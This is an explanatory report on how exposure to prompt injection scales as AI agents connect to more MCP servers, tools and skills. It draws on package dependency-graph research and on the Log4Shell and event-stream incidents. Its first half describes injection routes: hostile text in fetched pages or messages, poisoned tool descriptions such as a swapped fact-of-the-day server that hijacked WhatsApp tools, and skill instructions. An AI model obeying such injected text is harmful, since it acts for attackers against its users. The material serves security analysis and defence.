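# How exposure to prompt injection grows as AI agents connect to more tools

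## How agents use tools and how injected instructions reach them

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. The agent's user rarely writes these tools, which come from software companies, volunteers, and people who built one for themselves and put it online. Tools also return text written by many other people, since anyone can write a web page or send an email, and some of that text may contain an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection (injection for short) is text from an outside source that a model wrongly treats as instructions to follow. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses,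 put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models.

An agent with a single tool gives an attacker few openings, but agents can have dozens of tools at once. Most tools depend on other people's software, and some agents hand work to other agents, so many outside parties may influence one task. Software developers have faced a similar problem for years. Anyone who installs a program from npm, PyPI or Maven, the main public collections of JavaScript, Python and Java packages, also installs the other packages it depends on, and researchers have measured in detail how a flaw in one package spreads. It is less clear how well those measurements apply to agents, because a package does damage when its code runs, whereas a tool can do damage through the text it returns.

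### One tool call from request to result

Suppose a user pastes the address of a town council's page on rubbish collection into a chat application and asks for a summary. Many applications handle this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools.

Setup begins before the user makes a request. The application that contains the model, called the host in MCP, reads a configuration file that lists the MCP servers to connect to (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026, *MCP-Eco*). An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents. The host connects to each server separately, through a component called a client, and requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a schema (a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts) and usually a plain-language description. The host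 adds these entries to the text that the model reads.

When the request arrives, the model reads it together with the host's standing instructions and the tool entries, and picks a tool based only on those entries. It cannot open the page itself, so it outputs a short piece of structured text containing the fetching tool's name and the page's address. The host may then pause to ask the user for permission. In 2025 the MCP specification recommended, but did not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, urged developers to treat this recommendation as a requirement.

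If nobody refuses the call, the client sends it to the server. Until the summer of 2026, the client and server first performed a handshake and then kept a session open. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced as having a "stateless" core, each request is self-contained and carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the change also shifts security duties from the protocol to endpoints and developers. The server's code downloads the council's page and returns the text. The host adds this text to everything the model has read so far, and the model runs again on the standing instructions, tool entries, request and page together. It may then write the summary or call another tool, in which case the process repeats.

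A summary needs one pass, while planning a trip or fixing a bug may need dozens, many of which bring in text written by someone outside the conversation.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

By the second pass, the council's words and the user's words are in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes as input. The host adds markers to show where the user's turn and the tool's result begin, and developers train models to give those markers weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them with the same computation as the page. The model tends to put the user's instructions first because it was trained to. This tendency is stronger in some models than in others, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it.

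A program can keep commands separate from data by sending them to a database through different channels. The database then never executes the data, whatever it contains. This prevents SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection is named after. Language models have no separate channel for data, and it is not obvious how to give them one. A model can't summarize a web page without letting the page influence its output, and users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the installation steps in a project's documentation. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the agent can't determine either from the instruction alone.

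Huang and colleagues describe models' inability to perfectly distinguish instructions from data as a structural flaw. They planted controlled injections in tool descriptions across seven widely used hosts and found strong guardrails in some, including Claude Desktop, and high susceptibility in others, such as the code editor Cursor. The flaw makes injection possible in all seven, but how often it works depends on the model and the application around it. Willison's statement that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

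### Hosts, servers, skills and registries

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers and the two spent some months building it. The later dates come from *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Anthropic released MCP as open source on 25 November 2024. MCP gained support for remote servers in March 2025, formal governance in July, and a preview of an official registry in September. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which made its maintainers independent of any one vendor. The specification has had five releases, and more than 2,500 people have contributed to the project.

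Of these steps, remote servers matter most for exposure, because users do not control what runs on them. In April 2025, Willison wrote that MCP servers were usually programs that users installed and ran on their own computers. By 22 August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the official registry were available only remotely and 43.6% could only be installed locally, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026). A cautious user can pin a local server, that is, fix it to one exact version so that new releases do not install automatically. The operator of a remote server can change its code or tool descriptions between requests.

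Agents can also load skills, which are reusable packages of written instructions for a kind of task. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical skill as a main document containing a short header, with the name and purpose, and instructions in ordinary language, plus any scripts or reference files the skill's author includes. Unlike an MCP server, which provides functions, a skill mostly provides directions that the agent is supposed to follow, and these may call for further skills, software packages or MCP servers.

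People install packages, servers and skills from public catalogues called registries. The official MCP Registry is one of many. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) gathered listings from 17 catalogues, whose operators range from Baidu and Tencent to individuals. Developers can submit their own servers, and a listing alone is no evidence that anyone has checked what a server does.

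### Three entry points

The simplest way to inject instructions is through the content that a tool returns. Someone who can edit a web page, or post a comment under it, can add a passage addressed to AI systems. When an agent fetches the page, the passage reaches the model even though the tool works as intended and the server has no flaw. Huang and colleagues list PDFs, code comments, README files and package metadata among the other carriers. Willison describes a server that lets an agent read and send WhatsApp messages. Anyone who can message the user can put text in front of the model, even if no server in the system is malicious. The attacker doesn't have to deal with the toolmaker or persuade the user to install anything.

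Injected instructions can also arrive in tool descriptions, which users do not normally see. The host loads these descriptions at the outset, so they are in the model's input even if the agent never calls the tools. Security researchers call instructions that an attacker hides there tool poisoning. In a demonstration by the firm Invariant Labs, which Willison recounts, a server with a trivial fact-of-the-day tool changed how an agent used the WhatsApp tools of a different, legitimate server. It first presented a harmless description and swapped it later, and hosts at that time did not alert users to such changes. This attack is harder than planting text on a page, because the attacker must get a user to connect a malicious server or take over a legitimate one. If it succeeds, however, the host loads the attacker's text with every new task. The written part of a skill can carry injected instructions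 in a similar way, but agents are meant to follow what it says.

Attacks on a server's code, or on the packages it depends on, are a separate problem from prompt injection. An attacker may slip malicious code into a package, or exploit a server that passes unchecked text to the operating system's command line. These are ordinary software attacks that don't depend on a model mistaking data for instructions, and they could hit a program with no AI in it. Calling them prompt injection confuses the remedy. Willison counts errors like the unchecked command line among those that developers can easily fix. They can correct the code and release a new version, but they can't release a similar patch for the model's lack of a boundary between data and instructions.

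The two kinds of attack can be combined. Whoever controls a server's code also controls its tools' outputs and descriptions, and can use them to inject instructions. An injection may also lead an agent to call a tool whose code has a flaw. The test for whether a mixed incident involved injection is whether, at some step, a model followed text that it should have handled as data.

Willison stresses that the problem arises whenever a model has tools and may read untrusted text, whether the tools connect through MCP or another standard. MCP matters because it makes adding another tool very easy.

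### What exposure consists of

Exposure to injection depends on how many ways an injection can enter a system, how likely the model is to follow it, and how much it can then affect. Huang and colleagues rate hosts on similar criteria: whether untrusted input gets in, whether the host keeps different sources of text apart, whether tool calls need approval, and how much authority the model has.

Tools add to an agent's exposure in different ways and by different amounts. Web search exposes an agent to text written by millions of strangers, but searching alone changes little in the world. A payment tool brings in hardly any outside text but greatly increases the harm an injection could do if the agent follows it. A calculator adds little besides the text of its own description.

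If an agent encounters *k* injections and follows each with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that it follows at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten injections and 63% for a hundred. With a more resistant model, at *p* = 0.1%, the chance for a hundred injections falls back to about 10%, so a tenfold improvement in resistance roughly cancels a tenfold growth in attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that resists one wording will probably resist copies of it, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it everywhere. The formula therefore illustrates how risk grows with the number of attempts but doesn't forecast it. It also leaves out the damage, which depends on what the agent's other tools can do.

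The three parts do not necessarily grow together. A user may double the number of connected servers in the same month that a new model halves the chance of any one injection succeeding. A single added tool can also sharply increase what a successful injection would affect, because the agent can combine it with every tool it already has. The parts may also influence each other, as there is some evidence that the number of tools alone changes how a model behaves, even with no attacker present. Tang and colleagues gave the model GPT-5.6-Luna tasks with about 15 tools each and then added 50 random tools. The average share of task requirements that the model met fell from 76% to 70%. The drop was under one point with 30 extra tools, so the effect is not smooth, and worse performance on tasks without an attacker does not prove that a model is more likely to follow injections.

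### How large the ecosystem is

In two years the number of public MCP servers has gone from almost none to more than a hundred thousand. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao et al., 2025) found 8,060 valid servers in six catalogues crawled between 26 July and 12 September 2025. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An et al., 2026) reported 64,611 unique servers in July 2026. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported 124,267 unique projects and extracted 1,328,233 tools from their source code. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the official registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. On 5 December, *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the market tracker AgentMarketIndex, showed 78,140 listings, nearly all from that registry. If both counts used the same method, the registry more than tripled in fifteen weeks. Skills are far more numerous. The catalogue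 SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 on 6 June 2026, of which Jia and colleagues downloaded 1,434,046. They put the growth in public skills at ninefold in three months.

These figures do not form one series, so comparing them gives no reliable growth rate. Much of the disagreement comes from duplicates. Tang and colleagues started from 368,754 valid listings, about three for every distinct project. Abandoned and empty projects also contribute. Guo and colleagues excluded over half of their 16,950 entries because they were placeholders, inactive copies of other projects, or projects without working code. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched GitHub in June 2026 for *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* and found 148,919 repositories related to MCP. They kept 33,319 after removing toy projects, but that total also includes software that only uses the protocol.

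Many listed servers do not run. Afsar drew 400 locally installable servers at random from the official registry and tried each one once. Only 48.8% started and answered, 37.5% failed to start, and most of the rest needed credentials. A few more might have worked on a second attempt. Servers on the open internet also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the number of confirmed servers fell by 41.6% within 72 hours in July 2026. Counts can also be too low, because Tang and colleagues left out closed-source and remote-only servers, and public crawls can't detect the ones that companies run privately.

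For any one agent, the number of tools its host has connected matters more than the size of the catalogues. In Guo and colleagues' 2025 crawl, 80.9% of the 341 client programs could connect to only one server at a time, but a single server can provide many tools. Among the servers that ran in Afsar's sample, the median offered 8 tools and the largest offered 300. An agent connected to five typical servers would therefore have about 40 tool descriptions in its input before the user typed anything.

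Indirect measures suggest that use has grown faster than the listings. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits rose from just over 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. Automated build systems inflate such totals by downloading the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a more direct measure of exposure, because each one can return outside text to a model. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January.

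## What package dependency graphs measure

Software researchers measure how far a problem in one package can spread by drawing a dependency graph, a network of packages with arrows from each one to the packages it relies on. They can often draw the graph for a whole registry without installing anything, because packages usually come with a file that lists their direct dependencies. They then follow the arrows to find transitive dependencies. If A relies on B and B relies on C, then C is a transitive dependency of A.

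### Reach and implicit trust

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, defined two measures on this graph. The reach of a package is the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or through others. Its implicitly trusted packages are the ones it depends on itself, again directly or through others. The trust is implicit because a user who installs one package relies on all of these too, usually without having heard of most of them. For a set of packages *P*:

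- PR(*p*) = all other packages *q* in *P* from which a path of arrows leads to *p*
- ITP(*p*) = all other packages *q* in *P* to which a path of arrows leads from *p*

In any dependency graph, the average reach of a package equals the average number of trusted packages. If package A depends on package B, that pair adds one to B's reach and one to A's count of trusted packages, so both averages equal the number of such pairs divided by the number of packages.

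Two graphs with the same average can have very different worst cases. Take six packages, A to F. In the first graph, B, C, D, E and F each rely only on A. This gives five pairs and an average of 5/6, or 0.83. A has a reach of five, and no package trusts more than one other. In the second graph, D relies on A, B and C, while E and F rely only on A. The number of pairs and the average are the same, but the largest reach is three and D trusts three packages. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate this difference with a pair of graphs that have the same values. An attacker who can take over only one package would prefer the first graph, because taking over A affects all five others. A user of D is more exposed in the second, because a fault in any of three packages could affect D.

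The same paper extends both measures to maintainers, who in npm are the people with the right to publish new versions of a package.

- MR(*m*) = the combined reach of all packages that maintainer *m* can publish
- ITM(*p*) = all maintainers who can publish at least one package in ITP(*p*)

Counting people separately from packages matters because a developer may split one piece of work into twenty tiny packages. A user then trusts twenty packages but only one account, and anyone who steals that account's password gains control of all twenty.

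### The npm registry up to 2018

Zimmermann and colleagues collected metadata for 676,539 npm packages and their 5,386,239 releases, up to April 2018. Between 2011 and 2018, the average package's direct dependencies rose from 1.3 to 2.8, and its total dependencies, direct and indirect, rose to about 80. About 40 maintainers could publish changes to those dependencies. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 on average, though 643 of them relied on more than a hundred.

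Reach was very uneven. The five packages with the largest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 others depending on them, which is 20% to 25% of the registry. In 2015, 59 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and by 2018 there were 391. To estimate what several compromised accounts could do together, Zimmermann and colleagues started with the maintainer with the largest reach, then repeatedly added the one who increased the group's reach the most. Twenty maintainers were enough to reach more than half of all packages. The worst possible group of twenty is too hard to compute exactly at this scale, but it would reach at least as many. Attackers also don't need to take over one of the packages with the largest reach. The event-stream package, which an attacker took over in 2018, reached 5,466 packages, and 1,165 others had at least as large a reach.

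Some of the averages are inconsistent. Zimmermann and colleagues report an average reach of about 230 but only about 80 trusted packages, although their own definitions make the two equal. They also give 4,543,473 arrows for the whole graph, which is 6.7 per package rather than 2.8. This may be because some figures merge the dependencies of several releases of a package. If so, the reported reach of the top packages is also too high. The unevenness doesn't depend on these numbers, since other studies of npm found it with other data.

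The 2018 figures are out of date. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) puts npm at over 4 million packages, about six times as many. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample from a September 2023 list of the registry and kept the 1,077,946 packages that were still available. Of these, 61.3% depended on at least one other package, and 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere among the packages they relied on. Seven vulnerabilities accounted for a quarter of the cases. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) uses data from the same month to build a network of 1,566,434 packages with 7,873,239 arrows, or about five per package.

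### Why a few more direct links bring many more indirect ones

Each new dependency also adds its own dependencies, and theirs in turn. Suppose every package has *k* direct dependencies, the tree is *d* levels deep, and no package appears in it twice. The total is then *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d*. With four levels, *k* = 1.3 gives about 8 packages and *k* = 2.8 gives about 94, so the total grows almost twelvefold when *k* slightly more than doubles.

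In real trees, branches share many packages, which lowers the total, and some branches run much deeper than four levels. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, found that in January 2017 more than half of the npm packages that relied on others, but that no other package relied on, had a tree at least five levels deep. One small npm package, co, was a direct dependency of 2,507 packages and an indirect dependency of another 51,497. For more than half of the indirect group, it was five or more levels down. Maintainers choose their direct dependencies and usually know what they are, but many would not have known they were using co.

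A package's total can also jump because of a change its own maintainers didn't make. In the summer of 2015, a widely used package in CPAN, the Perl registry, gained 11 dependencies for about two months. The more than 16,000 packages that depended on it, directly or indirectly, gained them too.

The number of packages is a poor measure of how much code is involved, since one package may contain ten lines and another a whole web framework. Samaana, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and Security Risks of Technical Leverage*, instead measured lines of code in 142 popular npm libraries. Libraries with fewer than 10,000 lines of their own typically relied on 2.5 times as much code from direct dependencies as they contained themselves. Including one more level of dependencies raised the figure to 7.7 times.

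### PyPI, Maven and other ecosystems

Decan and colleagues compared npm with six other package networks, using data up to January 2017. In npm, NuGet (for .NET) and Cargo (for Rust), the median package with any dependencies had two direct ones but 21, 27 and 41 in total, respectively. The ratio of total to direct dependencies was still rising in these three but stayed level in the other four, which serve Perl, R, PHP and Ruby. They suggest that JavaScript's small standard library is part of the reason, because developers must get even basic functions from npm. CRAN, the R registry, also has stricter rules than the rest. It tests daily whether packages still work together and archives those whose maintainers don't fix them in time, which gives R developers a reason to limit their dependencies.

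All seven networks had hubs, which are packages that an unusually large share of the others depend on. Decan and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. The index would be 0 if every package with dependents had the same number of them, and close to 1 if a single package had them all. It ranged from 0.77 in NuGet to 0.87 in npm and was rising in all seven networks. In npm, 6% of the packages with any dependents received more than 80% of the direct dependency links.

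Decan and colleagues left out PyPI and Maven because packages there can work out their dependencies during installation, so the listed ones may be incomplete. *An Empirical Analysis of the Python Package Index (PyPI)* (2019) instead uses the import statements in the source code of more than 175,000 packages, on the grounds that the metadata is often wrong. Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025), in *PyPitfall*, had the Python installer do a dry run for each package and obtained results for 378,573. The longest chain they found had 23 levels, though its author seems to have built it to make the installer solve a Sudoku. The next longest, from a package for cloud software, had 22 levels and 49 dependencies.

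The newest PyPI study is by Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*. Their snapshot from February 2026 contains 718,750 packages and 2,070,814 direct dependencies, or 2.9 per package. They wanted to know which packages most deserve support, so they gave each one a score:

impact(*p*) = change in the maintenance score of *p* × (|PR(*p*)| + 1)

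The maintenance score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects recent activity in the project. In a simulation that raised every score to 10 or lowered it to 0, about 80% of the total impact came from 730 packages, 0.1% of PyPI. None of 10,000 random sets of 730 packages came close to that share. A package that relies on fifty of the 730 counts fifty times, so the 80% is not the share of PyPI that depends on them. The result does mean that reach in PyPI is about as concentrated as one would expect from npm.

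Maven Central is harder to compare with other ecosystems. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten ecosystems. Maven projects had on average 24.7 indirect dependencies for each direct one, against 4.3 for npm and 1.5 for PyPI. The npm ratio is lower partly because its direct dependencies include tools that only the package's own developers need, so it doesn't contradict npm's reputation for sprawling trees. The total per project is nearly the same, about 80 in Maven and 84 in npm, compared with only about 10 in PyPI. With 50 projects per ecosystem, Maven's average ratio is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.8 to 40.9.

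The evidence on the shape of the Maven network is more consistent. Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman (2025), in *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*, found a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most nodes have few links and a handful have enormous numbers. They also found 99.81% of the nodes in one connected piece, but this is weaker evidence of connectedness than it appears, because they grew their sample outwards from the 5,000 most connected components, and nodes collected that way are likely to be linked. The testing framework JUnit was among the top hubs. Developers use it to check their programs and seldom ship it to customers, so a component can be central in the graph but absent from most running software.

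Ogenrwot and colleagues also call the network small-world, which in network science means that a node's neighbours tend to be linked to each other and that short paths connect most pairs of nodes. *Inter-Package Dependency Networks in Open-Source Software* gives figures for both properties in an older case, the 19,504 packages of the Debian Linux system. The clustering coefficient, roughly the chance that two neighbours of a package are linked, was 0.52, and the average path had 3.34 steps. With paths this short, a fault can spread far in only a few steps. Zimmermann and colleagues use "small world" more loosely for npm, to mean a network in which dependencies connect packages densely.

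### Whether the npm network has become more robust

In *Node package manager's dependency network robustness* (2021), Hafner, Mur and Bernard were more optimistic about npm than Zimmermann and colleagues. They reconstructed the network for each year from 2012 to 2021 and identified the 100 most important packages by PageRank, which gives a package a high score when many important packages depend on it. The share of the network that relied on each of these packages rose, on average, until 2015 and then fell. The average number of direct dependencies per package was still growing, but more slowly, and among the top 50 packages it had dropped below the network-wide average by 2021. They linked this to a growing preference for packages with no dependencies and concluded that the network was becoming more robust.

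Their own simulation shows how much room for improvement there was. They took the largest connected part of the 2021 network, 782,332 packages, and removed hubs one at a time along with everything that depended on them. The first removal took out 29.7% of the packages, 12 removals took out 60%, and 130 took out 80%. Removing packages at random did little damage until one of them was a hub.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The 29.7% lost in the first removal is about 232,000 packages, well above the largest reach that Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2018. But the full registry had grown to 1,741,751 packages by then, so the loss was only 13% of it, compared with 25% for the top package in 2018. The comparison is rough because the studies built their graphs differently, but it fits a registry in which the biggest hubs gain dependents every year while the number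 of packages without dependencies grows even faster. The share of packages with any dependencies also seems to have fallen. Robinson and colleagues cite 81.3% for August 2015, compared with 61.3% in their own sample. A new package with no dependencies lowers a hub's share of the registry without making any existing project safer, so the number of dependents is a better guide to what an attacker could gain.

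Hafner and colleagues add that the fragility is probably not alarming, because companies and professional communities often support the most important packages. That support is hard to take for granted on PyPI, where Tsakpinis and colleagues found that 42.6% of the 730 packages with the most impact had a single maintainer. They counted any project hosted under a personal account as having one maintainer, even if others helped. The true share is therefore probably lower, but it would have to be far lower to be reassuring.

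### Declared and used dependencies

Reach is an upper bound on how many packages a fault can affect, because an arrow in the graph shows only that one package declared another as a dependency. A user may receive a version without the fault, or the program may never run the faulty code.

The version of a dependency alone makes a large difference to exposure. Mahon and colleagues checked the version ranges that PyPI packages accept against 67 known vulnerabilities. They found 4,655 packages, about 1%, that accepted only vulnerable versions of some dependency, so anyone who installed them got one. Another 141,044, or 37%, accepted both vulnerable and safe versions, so their users were exposed only if the installer selected a vulnerable one.

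Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, measured the gap between declared and used code. They collected about 3 million package releases that appeared on Maven Central between September 2021 and September 2022, along with 1,306 security reports. For each release, they identified all its dependencies and built a call graph, which records which pieces of code can call which others. They then searched for a chain of calls from the release to code that developers had later changed to fix a vulnerability. About 40% of the releases had a vulnerable package among their dependencies, but only about 14,000, less than 1%, had a chain of calls that reached the vulnerable code.

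The gap differs greatly from one vulnerability to the next, as four of the ten most widespread in the study of Mir and colleagues show:

| Component with the vulnerability | Releases that depend on it | Releases with a chain of calls to the faulty code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| jackson-databind | 233,430 | 1,153 | 0.5% |
| netty-codec-http | 142,177 | 90 | 0.06% |
| kotlin-stdlib | 82,060 | 32 | 0.04% |
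| dom4j | 47,820 | 1,438 | 3.0% |

The flaw in dom4j ranks last of the four by number of dependents but first by number of releases that could actually run the faulty code, so reach can be a poor guide even to the relative seriousness of flaws. Reach also ignores distance, counting a dependent ten levels away the same as a direct one. Mir and colleagues found 94% of the releases with a chain of calls to faulty code by looking only three levels down.

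Other studies find a smaller gap, although they count security alerts within particular applications rather than releases across a registry. *CAPE* (2026) reports that 43.3% of 6,138 alerts in 30 projects concerned code that the project could not reach. The figure was 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 27.4% for Python ones, and it ranged from zero to 76.1% across individual projects. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) describes an automated check of 12 Go projects that dismissed all but 31 of 121 alerts. *SCARVA* (2026) reports that VulTracer, which traces individual functions, removes 94% of the false alarms raised by npm's audit command. The size of the gap depends on the language, the kind of project and how detailed the analysis is. None of these results supports treating a declared dependency as proof of harm.

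A call graph drawn from source code can't show that the dependencies it marks as unreachable are safe, because it can miss calls that a program puts together while it runs. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) describes this problem in Python, where programs often pass functions around as values. It checks functions marked as unreachable by running the code. This can prove that a function is reachable, but a function that doesn't run may still be reachable with a different input. A call graph can also mark vulnerable code as reachable when the program never uses it under its default settings. *SCARVA* gives the example of a flaw in compression code inside the database MongoDB.

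The difference between declared and used dependencies matters much less for malicious code. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that npm runs the installation scripts of every package it installs, whether or not it is a direct dependency, with the user's permissions. An attacker who publishes a malicious version therefore doesn't need any program to call it. This makes reach close to the number of packages whose users are at risk, at least among those who receive that version.

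Injected instructions in a tool description are more like an installation script than a faulty function, because the host loads the description whether or not the agent calls the tool. The number of connected tools may therefore be a better guide to how much planted text reaches a model than the number of dependencies is to how much faulty code runs. But a model may ignore an injection it reads, whereas an installation script simply executes, and a dependency graph cannot represent that difference.

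## How single flaws spread through software: Log4Shell and other cases

A dependency graph shows where a fault could spread. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j that became public in December 2021, is the best-documented example of such spread. Programs use Log4j to log, or record, events such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation (Apache). The flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a particular kind of text.

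### Recorded text that ran as commands

The flaw came from a convenience feature. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), someone in the open-source community asked in July 2013 for Log4j to support lookups through JNDI, a Java service for finding data by name, and supplied the code. The Log4j team accepted it the same month. Vulnerable versions of the library searched the messages they logged for lookup expressions and carried out any they found. If an expression pointed to an attacker's server, Log4j could fetch code from there and run it.

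Much of what a server logs comes from strangers, such as the name someone types into a login form, so an attacker could exploit the flaw without an account or a mistake by a user. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0. The vulnerable feature had been in Log4j for eight years when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the problem on 24 November 2021.

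Software projects often keep a flaw secret, under an embargo, while they prepare a fix and warn their largest users. Apache judged that too many organisations used Log4j for an embargo to work, so it developed the fix in public. On 9 December a Chinese security company used the messaging service WeChat to post a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack. Apache released the fix the next day, earlier than planned. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company had found the flaw by studying a preliminary version of the fix, but could not confirm this. Five days after the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. Researchers found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache issued three further updates by 28 December, so people who had patched on the first day had to patch again.

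### How many packages depended on Log4j

Google (2021) used Open Source Insights, its service for tracing dependencies, to check every version of every package on Maven Central. In its corrected count, from 19 December, just over 17,000 packages, or about 4% of the registry, had at least one version that depended on log4j-core, the component with the flaw. The original count, from 16 December, was 35,863 packages, or over 8%. It had included packages that used only log4j-api, a companion component that turned out not to have the flaw. Cybersecurity Dive also reported the revision.

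Even 4% is unusually high. The average security advisory for Maven Central affects 2% of its packages, and the median affects less than 0.1%. The average is higher because a few flaws are in libraries that many other packages depend on.

Only about 7,000 packages in the first count declared Log4j as a direct dependency. The other four fifths depended on it through another package. Google found it five levels down the dependency chain in a majority of cases and as many as nine levels down in some. Google did not repeat this analysis for the corrected count, so the proportions for log4j-core alone may differ somewhat.

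The flaw was hard to find as well as fix because Log4j was often several layers deep in other software. The Board noted that nobody had a list of Log4j's users, or even of the products that contained it, so organisations had to search their own systems. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

### Repair from the deepest layer up

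Suppose an online shop's software uses a payment package, which uses a networking package, which uses Log4j. Java developers usually name one version of each dependency, and the installer uses that version unless a different one appears nearer the top of the dependency tree. When Apache releases a fixed Log4j, the shop keeps using the old one. Unless a version named nearer the top overrides it, the shop must wait for the networking package's maintainers to release a version that requires the fixed Log4j, and then for the payment package's maintainers to release one that requires the new networking package.

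If Log4j is five levels down, the maintainers of four packages have to act in turn. If each has a 90% chance of acting within a year of being able to, the probability that all four do is 66%. It falls to 41% if each has an 80% chance. Maintainers don't act independently, and the publicity around Log4Shell hurried many of them at once, but the arithmetic shows why depth matters even when most people are diligent. The shop's developers can also list the fixed Log4j themselves, which overrides everything below because the installer uses the version nearest the top. However, they have to know that Log4j is there, and the older packages have to work with the new version.

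By 16 December, the maintainers of 4,620 packages, about 13% of the first count, had released a fixed version. Google called this a rapid response. Three days later the share was 25%, but of a smaller, corrected total. That is about 4,300 packages, so the higher percentage doesn't show that repair had sped up. For earlier critical flaws in Maven packages, maintainers had fixed only 48% of the affected packages, and Google expected full repair to take years. These figures count a package as fixed once a safe release exists, even if users haven't installed it.

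On npm, developers more often accept a range of versions, and the installer then picks up a fix the next time someone builds the program. A fix can therefore reach the program without an update from the intermediate maintainers. Many developers lose part of this advantage by using lock files, which record the exact version of every dependency and, as Zimmermann and colleagues describe, hold back a fix until someone regenerates the file. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that for most of the period they studied, between 30% and 40% of npm packages relied on code with a published flaw and no patch. Developers may also have good reasons to wait. Decan and colleagues cite a study of Apache projects in which developers were reluctant to upgrade dependencies because a change in one package can break the packages that use it.

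The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Two years after the disclosure, the security firm Veracode examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found that 2.8% still had a version with the Log4Shell flaw (*State of Log4j Vulnerabilities*, 2023). The report's headline figure of 38% consists mostly of applications on Log4j 1.2, an older version with other flaws but not this one. Veracode's customers pay to have their software scanned, so the share elsewhere is probably higher than 2.8%.

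### Removals, malicious releases and a worm

When Log4Shell was disclosed in December 2021, the flawed code had already been in place for years, so only the fix had to spread through the dependency graph. Some incidents on npm spread differently.

In March 2016, the developer of left-pad, a few lines of code that pad text to a given length, withdrew it and his other packages from npm after a dispute over a package name. Programs that were already installed kept working, but new builds that needed left-pad failed because the installer couldn't find it. Decan and colleagues report that thousands of direct and indirect dependents broke, including Atom, a text editor, and Babel, a widely used tool for converting JavaScript code. Another developer published a replacement within minutes, but it fixed only some of the builds, because some packages, including some that Atom and Babel relied on indirectly,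 required the exact version that had been removed. The failures ended about two and a half hours after they began, when npm restored the original.

Left-pad was as deep in many dependency trees as Log4j, but its repair took hours because the registry could restore exactly what was missing, without any maintainer in between having to release anything. npm later restricted when authors can withdraw packages that others depend on. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the growth in npm's indirect dependencies slowed around 2016, even after they excluded packages by left-pad's author. They repeat a suggestion by Decan and colleagues that the incident made developers more cautious, but neither group tested it.

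A malicious release reaches users through the same dependencies as an ordinary update. In 2018 an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package, to share publishing rights, then removed him and became the sole owner. Users who received the attacker's release thought they were getting routine maintenance. JavaScript does not separate privileges between packages, so code in any package can do whatever the whole program can, including reading files and using the network.

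The package's reach of 5,466 greatly overstates the damage, because the attacker wrote the code to act only inside one bitcoin wallet application. This narrow targeting also helped hide it. No security measure caught the code in the weeks before November 2018, when a developer looking into an unexpected warning found it. npm then removed it.

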